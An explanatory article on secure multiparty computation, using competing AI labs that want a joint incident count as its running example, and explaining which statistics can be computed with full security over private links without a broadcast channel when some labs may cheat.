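# Joint statistics among competing AI developers without a trusted party: what can be computed when some may cheat and there is no broadcast channel

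## What does it mean for rival AI developers to compute a statistic without a trusted party?

Secure multiparty computation is a branch of cryptography that studies how several parties, each with private data, can compute a function of all the data together while learning only the result. Andrew Yao introduced the idea in 1982, according to *An Introduction to Secret-Sharing-Based Secure Multiparty Computation* (Escudero, 2022). The standard toy example is two millionaires who want to find out which is richer without disclosing their fortunes.

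Suppose several competing AI developers ("labs" for short) want to know how many safety incidents they had in total last quarter. A lab's own count could embarrass it or help a rival, so no lab wants to show its count to the others, and there may be no outsider they all trust with it. Cryptography can replace the outsider, though sometimes only partly, depending on the statistic, how many labs may cheat, and how the labs can communicate.

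### The trusted clerk

To compute a statistic without a trusted party, rival labs follow a protocol, a set of rules for what each of them computes and sends at each step. Cryptographers judge this real-world protocol against an ideal world in which the labs have a trusted clerk. Each lab gives its figure to the clerk over a perfectly private line. The clerk computes the agreed function, gives every lab the result and discloses nothing else.

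A protocol is secure if cheaters can do no more harm when the labs run it than when the labs use the clerk. Cohen (2016), in *Studies on Full Security in Multiparty Computation*, describes the test with an outside observer who supplies all the inputs and receives all the outputs, including anything the cheaters choose to report. The protocol passes if the observer cannot tell whether the labs ran it or used the clerk.

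Defining security by comparison with the clerk covers attacks that nobody has thought of yet. The alternative is to list the things that must not happen, but according to *A Pragmatic Introduction to Secure Multi-Party Computation* (Evans, Kolesnikov and Rosulek, 2018), nobody would know when such a list was complete.

It also determines what does not count as an attack. A lab can lie to the clerk about its own figure or decline to take part, and no protocol can prevent either. A lab can also draw conclusions from the result. If three labs learn their total, any two can pool their figures and subtract them from the total to get the third's. That is a reason to be cautious about computing a total for three labs, but it isn't a flaw in the protocol, because the clerk would have given them the same total.

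### Three labs add their incident counts

Three hypothetical labs, A, B and C, have 12, 30 and 7 incidents. They agree beforehand that no lab will enter more than 50, so the total cannot exceed 150. They do all their arithmetic modulo 151, keeping only the remainder after division by 151. Since every possible total is smaller than 151, the remainder is the total itself. Escudero gives the general rule that, with a large enough modulus, the labs get the same answer as they would with ordinary arithmetic.

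Each lab now splits its count into three shares. A picks two numbers at random between 0 and 150, say 40 and 55, and computes the third so that all three add up to 12 modulo 151. The third share is 68, because 40 + 55 + 68 = 163 and 163 − 151 = 12. A keeps the first share and sends the second to B and the third to C. B and C do the same with their counts.

| | Share held by A | Share held by B | Share held by C | Sum modulo 151 |
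| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A's count | 40 | 55 | 68 | 12 |
| B's count | 77 | 21 | 83 | 30 |
| C's count | 9 | 60 | 89 | 7 |
| Column total | 126 | 136 | 89 | 49 |

Each lab adds up the column of shares it holds and announces the total. (C's total equals C's own share only by coincidence, because the other two shares in its column, 68 and 83, add up to 151, which is 0 modulo 151.) The three totals add up to 351, which is 49 modulo 151, so the labs had 49 incidents between them.

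During the run, A received two shares, 77 and 9, and two column totals, 136 and 89. Someone who knew only A's own shares and the result, 49, could draw the first three of these numbers at random and choose the fourth so that the column totals add up to 49. The simulated numbers would have exactly the same probability distribution as the messages A really received, so the messages give A nothing that it could not have generated from its own count and the result. This is how cryptographers prove privacy in general. They exhibit a procedure, called the simulator, that fabricates a cheater's view of the run from what the clerk would have given the cheater.

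Because the shares are random numbers modulo 151, a single share is compatible with every count from 0 to 50. Without a modulus, a share can leak information, as in a similar example from the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO). In ICO's *What is secure-multiparty computation (SMPC) and what does it do?*, three organisations with expenditures of £10,000, £15,000 and £20,000 find their average, £15,000, by splitting each figure into plain positive amounts. The third organisation gives the second a share of £9,000, so the second can conclude that the third spent at least that much. ICO warns that its example is simplified and that a real protocol needs further calculations to stop shares from leaking information.

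### What the last lab to speak can do

All this assumes that everyone follows the rules. Suppose instead that C waits until A has announced 126 and B has announced 136. C adds its own 89, learns that the total is 49, and sends nothing. A and B are left with 126 + 136, which is 111 modulo 151. Every total is still possible, depending on the missing number, so A and B know no more than they did before the run. C knows the total, and by subtracting its own 7 incidents it also learns that its two rivals had 42 between them. A protocol is fair if cheaters learn the result only if every honest participant does, so this simple scheme is not fair.

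C can do more harm by announcing a false number. If it announces 75 instead of 89, A and B compute a total of 35. Neither will notice the error, because 35 is larger than either lab's own count. But A and B alone had 42 incidents, so the clerk could not have produced a total of 35, whatever count C submitted. C can also announce 102, which makes the total 62. The clerk would have produced that total if C had submitted a count of 20, but C would have had to choose 20 before it knew anything about the other labs' counts, whereas here it chooses after learning their combined count.

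Requiring everyone to announce at the same moment does not solve this problem over a network. Cramer, Damgård and Nielsen (2009) point out in *Multiparty Computation, an Introduction* that a cheater can pretend its connection is hanging until the honest messages have arrived, so they assume that cheaters always see what honest participants send them in a round before choosing their own messages for that round. Most of the field makes the same assumption. Committing to the column totals first helps a little more. A cryptographic commitment fixes a number without showing it, which would stop C from changing 89 to 75 after seeing the other totals. But C could still learn everyone else's total and then refuse to reveal its own.

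### Five guarantees and the order among them

C's three manoeuvres break different things, and the literature has a name for each. Cohen lists five guarantees, with an auction as the illustration:

- Privacy: no lab learns anything beyond the result and what follows from the result together with its own figure. In an auction that publishes the highest bid, everyone learns an upper limit on the other bids and nothing else.
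- Correctness: any result that an honest lab receives is the right one for the figures entered. C's false total of 35 violates this.
- Independence of inputs: cheaters must choose their figures without reference to the honest ones. C's total of 62 violates this.
- Fairness: the cheaters learn the result only if every honest participant does. C's silence violates this.
- Guaranteed output: the cheaters cannot stop honest participants from receiving the result.

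Privacy does not guarantee independence. Some encryption schemes allow anyone to add 1 to an encrypted number without decrypting it. A bidder could take a rival's encrypted bid, add 1 and submit the result, outbidding the rival without learning the amount.

A protocol with all five properties has full security. Full security often cannot be achieved, so cryptographers also work with weaker levels, each defined by when the cheaters may order the clerk to stop. A run that ends without a result is called an abort.

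| Level | When cheaters can stop the clerk | What honest labs are left with |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full security | Never | The result |
| Fairness with abort | Before the clerk computes anything | The result, or nothing, in which case the cheaters have nothing either |
| Security with abort | After the clerk has given them the result | The result, or nothing while the cheaters know it |

All three levels include privacy, correctness and independence of inputs, and each level is at least as strong as the one below it. In Cohen's version of security with abort, either all honest labs receive the result or none does. Adding identified abort to either of the two lower levels ensures that if a cheater stops the run, all honest labs learn the name of at least one cheater.

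The difference between the two lower levels is large for labs. Under plain security with abort, a lab can look at the industry total and suppress it if it looks bad. Under fairness, the lab must decide whether to take part before it sees the total, so it cannot choose which results to suppress. It can still refuse every quarter because its own count is bad.

A protocol can be fair without guaranteeing output, though for a long time cryptographers used the two terms almost interchangeably. Cohen and Lindell show the difference with a small construction in *Fairness Versus Guaranteed Output Delivery in Secure Multiparty Computation*. They start with any protocol that guarantees output and add a first step in which every participant must announce "OK" to all the others. If anyone fails to, everybody stops. Any participant can now block the run, so output is no longer guaranteed, but the protocol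 is still fair because they can only block it before anyone has learned anything. Guaranteed output does imply fairness, because if honest participants always receive the result, cheaters can never be the only ones who have it.

With only two parties the distinction disappears. If the other side aborts, the honest party can enter a default value for it and compute the result alone. With three or more, the honest parties may not know whose figure to replace, and replacing an honest party's figure would corrupt the result. (In an election it would mean throwing away a valid vote.)

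Default values also limit what full security guarantees. In the formal definition, the clerk replaces any missing or inadmissible figure with a value fixed in advance. If the labs agreed on zero and C refuses from the outset to take part, A and B receive a total of 42. That result is guaranteed, and it is correct under the agreed rules, but it leaves out C's seven incidents.

### Who may cheat, and what connects the labs

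The number of participating labs is *n*, and *t* is the largest number of cheaters the protocol must withstand. A cheating lab (in the literature, a "corrupted party") may depart from the protocol in any way, such as sending false numbers, sending different numbers to different recipients, or falling silent. A milder, "semi-honest" adversary follows the protocol and only tries to learn what it can from the messages. The simple sharing scheme is adequate against that kind.

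The honest labs do not know which of the others are cheating. The theory also treats all cheaters as a single coordinated adversary that sees everything any of them sees. This may be too pessimistic for competing companies, since two labs that both want to cheat may have different goals. Cramer and colleagues defend the assumption by arguing that coordination is the worst case for the honest participants, so a protocol that is secure against coordinated cheaters is also secure against cheaters who do not cooperate.

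The literature uses two thresholds for the number of cheaters. An honest majority means that fewer than half of the participants cheat, so *t* < *n*/2. That allows one cheater among three labs and two among five or six. The stricter condition is that fewer than a third cheat, so *t* < *n*/3, which requires at least four labs to tolerate one cheater. The running example, three labs with one possible cheater, meets the first condition but not the second, which makes it harder than it looks. The bound *t* is an assumption that the labs make about one another, and if more than *t* of them cheat, the protocol's guarantees no longer apply.

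The other half of the model is the network, in which the labs communicate in synchronous rounds. In each round, every lab may send a message to every other, and all messages between honest labs arrive before the next round begins. A lab that has sent nothing by the deadline has therefore broken the rules. Without deadlines, nobody can distinguish a silent lab from a slow one, so, as Cramer and colleagues explain, a participant that must never get stuck can wait for only *n* − *t* of the messages. With three labs and one possible cheater, that means going ahead with two counts, and the missing count may belong to an honest lab with a slow connection.

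The labs send messages over a point-to-point network, which consists only of a private, authenticated link between each pair of labs. Each recipient knows who sent a message, and no third lab can read or alter it.

A point-to-point network does not include a broadcast channel, which guarantees that all honest recipients get the same message even if the sender cheats. Emailing everyone does not guarantee this. In the example, C could send the true column total, 89, to A and a false one, 75, to B. A would then believe that the industry had 49 incidents and B that it had 35, although both had followed the protocol. If they compared totals afterwards, B would have only A's word for what C had sent to A.

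*Characterization of Secure Multiparty Computation Without Broadcast* (Cohen, Haitner and colleagues, 2018) studies this setting, in which participants communicate in synchronous rounds over pairwise links, with no broadcast channel and no earlier exchange of keys. It concentrates on symmetric functions, which give every participant the same result, as an industry total would. The lack of a broadcast channel starts to matter once a third of the labs may cheat, because below that proportion the labs can build one out of their private links.

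### Shares that survive a silent lab

In the simple scheme, the labs need every share to recover anything, so any one lab can block the result by withholding its share. *How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) fixes this with a scheme in which any *k* of the *n* shares are enough to recover a number and any *k* − 1 reveal nothing about it. To withstand *t* cheaters, the labs set *k* to *t* + 1. With three labs and one possible cheater, any two shares are enough.

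The method relies on the fact that two points determine a straight line and one point does not. A hides its count, 12, as the height at *x* = 0 of a line with a random slope, say 12 + 20*x*, and gives the three labs the heights at *x* = 1, 2 and 3, which are 32, 52 and 72. B uses 30 + 100*x* and hands out 130, 79 and 28 (modulo 151 as before). C uses 7 + 45*x* and hands out 52, 97 and 142. Each lab adds the three heights it received, and the totals are 63, 77 and 91. These lie on the line 49 + 14*x*, whose height at *x* = 0 is the sum of the three counts. If C stops responding at the end, A and B can extend the line back to *x* = 0 from their own two points, computing 2 × 63 − 77 = 49. For larger *t*, the labs use curves of degree *t* instead of lines.

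The tradeoff is weaker protection against large coalitions. Any *t* + 1 labs that pool their shares can recover any other lab's figure, whereas in the simple scheme one withheld share keeps the figure hidden. The honest labs, who may number only *n* − *t*, must be able to recover the result, while the *t* cheaters must not be able to recover anything. Both are possible only if *n* − *t* is greater than *t*, which is the honest-majority condition.

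Shamir's scheme tolerates a lab that stops responding, but by itself it does not protect against a lab that lies. A cheating lab can hand out three shares that do not lie on any line, so protocols against active cheaters also need verifiable secret sharing, which binds each lab to a single value when it distributes its shares. A lab can also announce a false column total. If C announces 75 instead of 91, the three points no longer lie on one line, so A and B can tell that somebody lied. They cannot tell who, since any two of the three points define a line. With a fourth lab they could identify the liar, because the three honest points would lie on one line and no other line would pass through three of the four points.

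## Why does a missing broadcast channel matter once a third of the labs may cheat?

Without a broadcast channel, C can tell A that its column total is 89, which is true, and tell B that it is 100. A then computes an industry total of 49 incidents, and B computes 60. B could not detect the error even if A disclosed its own count, because the correct total would have been 60 if C had had 18 incidents instead of 7.

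A and B cannot resolve this by comparing what C told them, because B cannot tell whether C told them different numbers or told both of them 100 and A is lying to make C look bad. A likewise cannot tell whether C or B is cheating.

This problem is slightly older than secure multiparty computation. *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (Pease, Shostak and Lamport, 1980) considers fault-tolerant computers, whose processors exchange clock readings or sensor values and average them. A faulty processor can report different values to different neighbours, which then compute different averages. Ordinary networks allow this because, according to *On the Communication Complexity of Secure Multi-Party Computation With Aborts* (2024), they commonly consist only of pairwise connections.

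If C had to use a broadcast channel, A and B would compute with the same number. C could still send a false number, but the labs could deal with that too, because they would share a record of who said what.

### Settling disputes in public

When three labs, A, B and C, use Shamir's scheme and C announces a false number, A and B can tell that somebody lied, but not who. Rabin and Ben-Or solved this with information checking in *Verifiable Secret Sharing and Multiparty Protocols with Honest Majority* (1989).

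When A gives C a share, say 72, it also gives C a random tag, say 40. A then picks a random non-zero multiplier, say 10, computes 72 + 10 × 40 = 472, which is 19 modulo 151, and gives B the multiplier and the result, 10 and 19. B learns nothing about the share from these, because every possible share fits them with some tag. When C later reveals its share, it sends B the share and the tag, and B repeats the calculation. To falsely claim that its share is 60, C needs a tag that makes the result 19 again. Only 11 does, and since C does not know the multiplier, its chance of picking the right tag is one in 150. A real protocol would use a much larger modulus.

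If A is honest, this works over private links alone. But a dishonest A could give B numbers that do not match C's tag, making an honest C look like a liar. To prevent this, A has to hand out many tags and matching pairs, and C asks B to reveal a random half of the pairs for inspection. B reveals them over the broadcast channel, and A must either approve them or broadcast a replacement. If C still expects B to reject its share, C broadcasts a demand that A publish the share.

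Other protocols use public complaints in a similar way. Asharov and Lindell (2011), in *A Full Proof of the BGW Protocol for Perfectly-Secure Multiparty Computation*, describe a version for groups in which fewer than a third cheat. With a fourth lab, D, and one possible cheater, A could hide its count of 12 in the corner of a grid in which every row and every column follows a straight line (modulo 151):

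| | Column 0 | Column 1 (A) | Column 2 (B) | Column 3 (C) | Column 4 (D) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Row 0 | 12 | 19 | 26 | 33 | 40 |
| Row 1 (A) | 32 | 43 | 54 | 65 | 76 |
| Row 2 (B) | 52 | 67 | 82 | 97 | 112 |
| Row 3 (C) | 72 | 91 | 110 | 129 | 148 |
| Row 4 (D) | 92 | 115 | 138 | 10 | 33 |

A sends each lab only its own row and column. The lab's ordinary Shamir share is the entry in column 0 of its row. B and C now share two entries, 97 and 110, where one lab's row crosses the other's column, and they can compare these without learning anything new about A's count.

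If the entries differ, either A handed out inconsistent lines or one of the two labs is lying. Each lab that sees a mismatch broadcasts its own version of the disputed entries. A must then broadcast the whole row and column of any lab whose version is wrong. The others check the published lines against their own and broadcast "consistent" if everything matches. If fewer than *n* − *t* labs do so, everyone rejects A's sharing. An honest A never has to publish an honest lab's row and column, because that lab's complaint contains the right entries.

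This depends on every honest lab seeing the same complaints and replies. If A could show one set of lines to B and another to D, one might accept the sharing while the other rejected it, and they would then compute with different data.

### One third and one half

In 1988, two teams (Ben-Or, Goldwasser and Wigderson; Chaum, Crépeau and Damgård) found protocols that compute every function with full security over private links if fewer than a third of the participants cheat. *Information-theoretic security without an honest majority* (Broadbent and Tapp, 2007) also states that if a third or more may cheat, there are functions that no such protocol can compute.

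Asharov and Lindell give some intuition for the one-third threshold. Shares that lie on a curve of degree *t* form an error-correcting code, and *n* of them allow the honest labs to correct up to (*n* − *t* − 1)/2 false ones. With four labs and one cheater (*n* = 4, *t* = 1), the honest labs can correct one false share, which is enough. With three labs and one cheater, the formula gives a half, so they cannot correct any.

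With private links and a broadcast channel, labs can compute any function with full security as long as fewer than half of them cheat, even if the cheaters have unlimited computing power. Rabin and Ben-Or proved this with a protocol that has a small probability of error. The labs can make that probability as small as they like, but Rabin and Ben-Or also proved that they cannot make it zero once a third may cheat. Rabin and Ben-Or report that many researchers had conjectured, before this protocol refuted it, that tolerating a third or more cheaters would require unproven assumptions about the difficulty of breaking codes, even with a broadcast channel.

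That leaves a range, from a third up to a half, in which labs can compute every function with a broadcast channel but only some without one. It includes three labs with one cheater, and five or six labs with two. Below this range, labs can build their own broadcast channel out of private links, but the 1980 paper showed that they can't do so within it.

### Why three labs cannot build a broadcast channel

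To build a broadcast channel from private links, the labs relay messages. With four labs and at most one cheater, the procedure of Pease and colleagues takes two rounds. In the first, C sends its number to the other three labs. In the second, each of them tells the other two what it received. Each of the three then has three reports of C's number and takes the majority, or a fixed default if there is no majority.

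Suppose C sends 89 to A and D but 100 to B. A holds the reports 89, 100 and 89, B holds 100, 89 and 89, and D holds 89, 89 and 100, so all three settle on 89. If C sends each lab a different number, all three hold the same three numbers and choose the default. If C is honest but B misreports what C said, A and D each still have two true reports and one false one. In general, the procedure takes *t* + 1 rounds and needs at least 3*t* + 1 labs.

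With three labs, each recipient has only two reports, so it cannot take a majority. But Lamport recalls, in a note on the paper by Pease and colleagues, that people had generally assumed a three-processor system could tolerate one faulty processor.

*The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) gave the problem its familiar name by retelling it as a story about generals, some of them traitors, who are besieging a city and must agree by messenger on whether to attack. The paper's argument also applies to the labs. Suppose A hears 89 from C, and hears from B that C said 100. If C is honest and B is lying, A must record 89, because a broadcast channel must deliver an honest sender's number. But A receives the same messages if B is honest and C has told A and B different numbers, so A must record 89 then too. By the same reasoning, B must record the 100 it heard from C.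 So whenever C tells them different numbers, the two honest labs record different numbers.

Lamport and colleagues warn readers to be very suspicious of arguments like this one, because informal reasoning about such algorithms often goes wrong. The 1980 paper rigorously proves the conclusion for procedures with any number of relaying rounds, even infinitely many.

Adding more labs without lowering the proportion of cheaters does not help. If six labs could build a broadcast channel that withstood two cheaters, then three labs could build one that withstood one cheater, by each playing the part of two labs. Settling for approximate agreement does not help either. Lamport and colleagues show that three generals are no better off if they only need to attack within ten minutes of each other and within ten minutes of the time a loyal commander orders. The labs therefore cannot fix the problem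 by accepting slightly different versions of C's number.

### A ring of simulated labs

None of this proves that three labs cannot compute a total, because a broadcast channel is only one possible means of doing so. Cryptographers already knew that a few functions can be computed without one, such as an alarm that goes off if any participant triggers it. For most functions, nobody knew whether this was possible, even with three participants and one cheater, until Cohen and colleagues found a general attack.

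The attack works against any consistent protocol, meaning one in which all honest labs end with the same output as long as no more than *t* labs cheat. It builds on the "hexagon argument" from Fischer, Lynch and Merritt's *Easy impossibility proofs for distributed consensus problems* (1986). They took a supposed broadcast protocol for three participants, joined two copies of it into a ring of six, and showed that its guarantees would contradict each other there, so no such protocol can exist. Cohen and colleagues use a much longer ring that a cheater can actually run.

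We can take any consistent protocol for A, B and C that finishes in ten rounds and connect ten copies of each lab's program in a circle: A1, B1, C1, A2, B2, C2 and so on to C10, which connects back to A1. Each program exchanges messages with copies of the other two labs' programs, as in the real protocol. For example, every copy of A sits between a copy of C and a copy of B. All thirty programs can therefore run as usual.

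Any two neighbouring programs in the ring must produce the same output. For example, a single cheating C could simulate the other 28 programs on its own computer and send the real A and B the same messages that A4 and B4 receive from the rest of the ring. The protocol guarantees that two honest labs produce the same output whatever C does, so A4 and B4 must too. The same argument applies to B4 and C4, with A as the cheater, and to C4 and A5, with B as the cheater. Since every program agrees with its neighbours, all thirty must produce the same output.

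**Nothing that happens at A1 or B1 can affect A5 before the protocol ends.** A message crosses one link per round, and the protocol stops after ten rounds. By the shortest route, A5 is twelve links from A1 and eleven from B1.

A cheating C can combine these two facts. Before the real run, it simulates the whole ring, using made-up inputs (all zeros will do) and random numbers wherever the programs call for them, and records the output of A5, which Cohen and colleagues call *y\**. During the real run, C simulates the ring again with the same inputs and random numbers, except that the real A and B unknowingly take the places of A1 and B1. C sends A whatever C10 would send, and B whatever C1 would send.

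The real A and B have their own counts and make their own random choices, so the messages near them differ from those in the rehearsal. But no difference can reach A5 in ten rounds, so A5 outputs *y\** again. All programs in the ring produce the same output, so the real A and B also output *y\**. Their counts of 12 and 30 don't affect it.

This attack is a systematic version of telling A the number 89 and B the number 100, because A and B are each talking to a different copy of C. It would fail with a broadcast channel, since C could not send them different messages. C does not need to break any encryption or read what A and B send each other. It also needs only modest computation, at most about twenty times what the three labs together need for an honest run, because it simulates ten copies of the protocol twice.

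### How reliable the attack is

Real protocols may have a small chance of failure. Let *δ* be the highest probability that a cheater can make honest labs output different results, and let *q* be the number of rounds. Each link of the ring breaks with probability at most *δ*, and fewer than 3*q*/2 links separate the real labs from the program whose output C wrote down, so the attack fails with probability at most (3/2)*qδ*.

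For ten rounds, that bound is 15*δ*. If the honest labs disagree at most once in a billion runs, C fails at most 15 times in a billion. Improving the protocol's consistency therefore makes the attack more reliable. Adding rounds barely helps against the attack, because C can use a longer ring. With the same *δ*, the bound doesn't reach 1 until around 670 million rounds.

Cohen and colleagues also cover protocols that have no fixed number of rounds and stop at a random time. If the average number of rounds is *q*, the cheater builds a ring of 2*q* copies and runs the rehearsal for 2*q* rounds. The chosen program has at least a one-half chance of finishing by then. If it hasn't finished, the cheater starts again with new random numbers, up to *z* times. The probability of failure is then at most 2(3*q* + 1)*δ* + 2^(−*z*), so thirty attempts reduce the last term to less than one in a billion.

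### One lab out of five

The attack extends to larger groups by treating several labs as one. When *t* is at least a third of *n* but less than half, Cohen and colleagues divide the labs into two blocks of *t* and one block of *n* − 2*t*, which takes C's role. No block has more than *t* members, so a protocol that is consistent against *t* cheaters is also consistent when any one block cheats, as in the three-lab case. The bound on failure rises only slightly, to (3*q*/2 + 1)*δ*.

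So *n* − 2*t* cheaters are enough to dictate the output, even though the designers planned for *t*. For small groups the formula gives the following numbers:

| Labs | Cheaters the protocol must withstand | Blocks | Cheaters who can dictate the output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 2 | 2, 2, 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 2 | 2, 2, 2 | 2 |
| 7 | 3 | 3, 3, 1 | 1 |
| 9 | 3 | 3, 3, 3 | 3 |
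| 9 | 4 | 4, 4, 1 | 1 |

If five labs want a protocol that keeps the honest labs in agreement even when two others cheat, a single cheater can choose the output for everyone. If they instead protect against only one cheater, which is less than a third of the labs, they can compute any function with full security, and a lone cheater can do nothing worse than lie about its own figure.

The proof explains why requiring a protocol to tolerate more cheaters can reduce what the labs can compute. In the ring for five labs, a block of one lab sits next to a block of two. These three labs must agree only because the protocol guarantees their agreement whatever the other two do. A protocol designed for one cheater does not guarantee this, so the chain of agreement that carries *y\** to the honest labs breaks between the two blocks.

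### Coin flips

Labs might also want a shared random bit, for example to decide which of two labs an auditor visits first. No lab has a private input here, so there is nothing to keep secret. The honest labs only need to end up with the same bit and to know that cheaters have not chosen it.

The labs cannot generate a fair random bit over private links if a third of them may cheat. The output *y\** that the cheaters can force on the honest labs depends on the random numbers in the rehearsal, and the cheaters can rehearse as often as they like before the run begins. At least one of the two bits, say 0, comes up in no more than half of the rehearsals. The cheaters repeat the rehearsal until it produces something other than 0, then force that output. The chance that thirty rehearsals all produce 0 is less than one in a billion, so the bit is practically never 0, although it should be 0 half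 the time. Cohen and colleagues conclude that no consistent protocol for three or more participants can guarantee any meaningful limit on the bias.

With a broadcast channel and an honest majority, the labs can flip an unbiased coin. Even without an honest majority, Cleve's 1986 protocol lets them make the bias small, as Cohen and colleagues note.

Fischer and colleagues' argument against broadcast also applies to participants who already share a string of random bits, so a shared coin would not be enough to build a broadcast channel. Coin flipping could therefore have been possible where broadcast is not, and the ring attack was needed to rule it out.

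### When the forced output is an abort

The output *y\** that the cheaters force may also be "abort", because a consistent protocol may end without a result as long as all honest labs abort together. In that case, the attack only lets a cheater call off the run. Labs that can accept this have far more options.

Full security does not allow an abort, so *y\** has to be an actual result. With the trusted clerk, cheaters can only choose their own inputs, and a fully secure protocol must give them no more power than that. They must therefore be able to make the clerk output *y\** by choosing their inputs, whatever the honest labs enter.

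For the incident total, C has no such input. If A and B both enter 0, the total is at most 50, and if they both enter 50, it is at least 100. No single total is possible in both cases, so C cannot force one. By the theorem of Cohen and colleagues, three labs with only private links therefore cannot compute their total with full security against even one cheater. The functions that can be computed with full security are those with a particular output that any *n* − 2*t* labs can force by their choice of inputs, just as any single lab can set off an alarm.

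## Which statistics can still be guaranteed, and for how many labs?

The theorem of Cohen and colleagues, which rules out the exact total for three labs with one cheater, applies whenever the number of labs that may cheat, *t*, is at least a third but less than half of the total number of labs, *n*. In that range, labs with only private links can compute a symmetric function with full security if and only if it is (*n* − 2*t*)-dominated.

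A function is *k*-dominated if there is a single output, *y\**, that any *k* labs can force by choosing their entries, whatever the others enter. The alarm, for example, is 1-dominated because any one lab can force the output "yes".

The ring attack proves the "only if" half. The "if" half holds because a protocol exists for every function that meets the condition. That protocol withstands cheaters with unlimited computing power, apart from a tiny probability of error, and the ring attack needs only modest computing power. Better encryption would therefore not add any functions to the list unless the labs had exchanged keys beforehand.

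Many protocols guarantee output against any minority of cheaters without this restriction, but they assume a broadcast channel. For example, an extension of *SLIDE* (2026), a protocol for shuffling secret-shared data, provides this guarantee but assumes a broadcast channel as well as private links.

### One forced output for every group

The definition requires a single output that every group of *k* labs can force. If every group can force some output, but not necessarily the same one, the function is only weakly *k*-dominated.

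Cohen and colleagues illustrate the difference with four participants who each enter yes or no. The output is "yes" if A and B both enter yes, or if C and D both do. A and B can force "yes" by both entering yes, but they can't force "no", because C and D might both enter yes. A and C can force "no" by both entering no, since that leaves neither pair complete, but they can't force "yes", because B and D might both enter no. Every pair can force one of the two outputs, but no single output can be forced by all pairs, so the function is weakly 2-dominated but not 2-dominated. If any two yeses were enough to produce a "yes", every pair could force "yes" and the function would be 2-dominated.

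The labs need a single output to fall back on when a run fails. The honest labs may not know who caused the failure, so the fallback has to be an output that any group large enough to cause the failure could have forced anyway.

The ring attack shows that each group of *n* − 2*t* labs can force some output, but not that all groups force the same one. Cohen and colleagues prove that they do when *t* is at least *n*/3, which means each group contains at most a third of the labs. Two groups with no member in common must force the same output, because both could act in the same run and the run has only one output. Two different groups that overlap have fewer than 2*n*/3 members between them, so enough labs remain to form a third group that overlaps with neither. Each of the two must force the same output as the third, and therefore as each other. The argument doesn't apply to the four-party example,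 because the pairs A–B and A–C leave only D, and a third pair would need two labs.

### A protocol with two thresholds

For the "if" half, Cohen and colleagues rely on a protocol from Fitzi, Hirt and colleagues' *Two-Threshold Broadcast and Detectable Multi-Party Computation* (2003). This protocol has two limits on the number of cheaters, *t*₁ and *t*₂, whereas most have one and guarantee nothing beyond it. With up to *t*₁ cheaters, it is fully secure. With more than *t*₁ but no more than *t*₂, the cheaters can stop the run, but only before they have learned anything, and all honest labs then know that it has stopped. The protocol works for any function, provided that *t*₁ + 2*t*₂ is less than *n*.

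The labs set *t*₂ to *t* and *t*₁ to *n* − 2*t* − 1, the largest value that satisfies the condition. They then add the rule that every honest lab outputs *y\** if the run stops.

Suppose six labs, up to two of which may cheat, want to know whether at least two of them have seen a certain failure in their models. Cohen and colleagues use this function as an example in their conference slides, though they don't apply it to labs. Here *t*₁ is 1, *t*₂ is 2 and *y\** is "yes". If lab F is the only cheater, it cannot stop the run, so the worst it can do is enter a false answer. If labs E and F both cheat, they can stop the run, which makes the four honest labs output "yes". But E and F could have got the same result from the trusted clerk by both entering "yes". Stopping the run also teaches them nothing, because they know in advance what the honest labs will output.

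The same reasoning works for any dominated function. Stopping a run takes at least *t*₁ + 1 = *n* − 2*t* cheaters, and any *n* − 2*t* labs can force *y\** through their entries. Stopping the run therefore has the same effect as choosing those entries. The security proof uses this equivalence by having the simulator send the clerk the entries that force *y\** whenever the cheaters stop the real run.

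The theorem's bound is tight. Fitzi and colleagues proved that no protocol can have two such thresholds if *t*₁ is above zero and *t*₁ + 2*t*₂ is *n* or more. The labs therefore cannot raise *t*₁ any further, and the smallest group that can stop a run is the same size as the smallest group that can carry out the ring attack.

### How the honest labs agree that a run has failed

If A believed the run had failed and output *y\**, while B output a computed result, the labs would be worse off than with no protocol. They must all agree on whether the run failed, and they have no broadcast channel to announce it.

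Fitzi and colleagues get around this by testing the network before any lab enters a figure. The test uses a weaker kind of broadcast, in which each recipient gets a message and a grade for how sure it can be that the others have the same one.

For six labs with thresholds of 1 and 2, the core of this graded broadcast takes two rounds for a yes-or-no message. In the first round, each lab tells every other lab the value it received from the sender. A lab keeps its value if at least four of the six reports, including its own, agree with it, and otherwise marks itself undecided. In the second round, the labs exchange what they kept, and each adopts the more common value. A lab that counts at least five of the six reports in favor of that value can be certain that every honest lab has adopted it too.

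The result is certain because, with at most two cheaters, at least three of the five supporting answers come from honest labs. The opposite value can then have at most three reports in the first round, one from the remaining honest lab and two from cheaters. An honest lab needs four reports to keep a value, so none keeps the opposite one. In the second round, every honest lab therefore sees at least three answers for the right value and at most two against it.

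The full procedure runs this step twice. Between the two runs, any lab that is still unsure adopts the value held by one designated lab. With one cheater, all honest labs end up certain. With two, an honest sender's message still reaches everyone correctly, but a cheating sender may be able to leave the labs with different messages, in which case no honest lab will be certain.

The labs use graded broadcast to set up a type of digital signature whose security does not depend on the cheaters' computing power. Each lab then votes on whether it was certain of every message during the setup. It sends its vote to the others directly, and again through a broadcast procedure that relies on the new signatures. A lab accepts the setup if it counts at least three favourable direct votes and at least five favourable broadcast votes.

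This rule makes all honest labs reach the same decision. Suppose A accepts. At most two of the favourable direct votes it received came from cheaters, so at least one honest lab was certain of every message. The setup must then have worked, so every lab saw the same broadcast votes. Of the five or more favourable broadcast votes, at least three came from honest labs, which also voted in favour directly. Every honest lab therefore reaches both quotas and accepts.

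If the labs accept, they have a working broadcast channel and can run a protocol such as Rabin and Ben-Or's, which two cheaters out of six cannot stop. If they reject, the cheaters have learned nothing, because no lab has entered its figure yet. The test is slow because six labs have to allow up to 342 rounds of messages before they vote, according to the formula in Fitzi and colleagues' paper.

### When one lab can stop the run

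With three labs and one cheater, or five labs and two cheaters, *n* − 2*t* is 1 and *t*₁ is 0, so even one cheater can stop the run. Fitzi and colleagues construct their protocol only for *t*₁ above zero and refer to earlier work for the rest. For these cases, Cohen and colleagues instead use a theorem by Cohen and Lindell about functions with a "default output" that any single participant can force. If the participants can compute such a function fairly, they can also compute it with guaranteed output by running the fair protocol and outputting the default if it stops.

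The fair protocol depends on detectable broadcast, which comes from *Detectable byzantine agreement secure against faulty majorities* (Fitzi, Gottesman and colleagues, 2002). Detectable broadcast is guaranteed to deliver the message only if every participant is honest, but the honest participants always agree on whether it worked.

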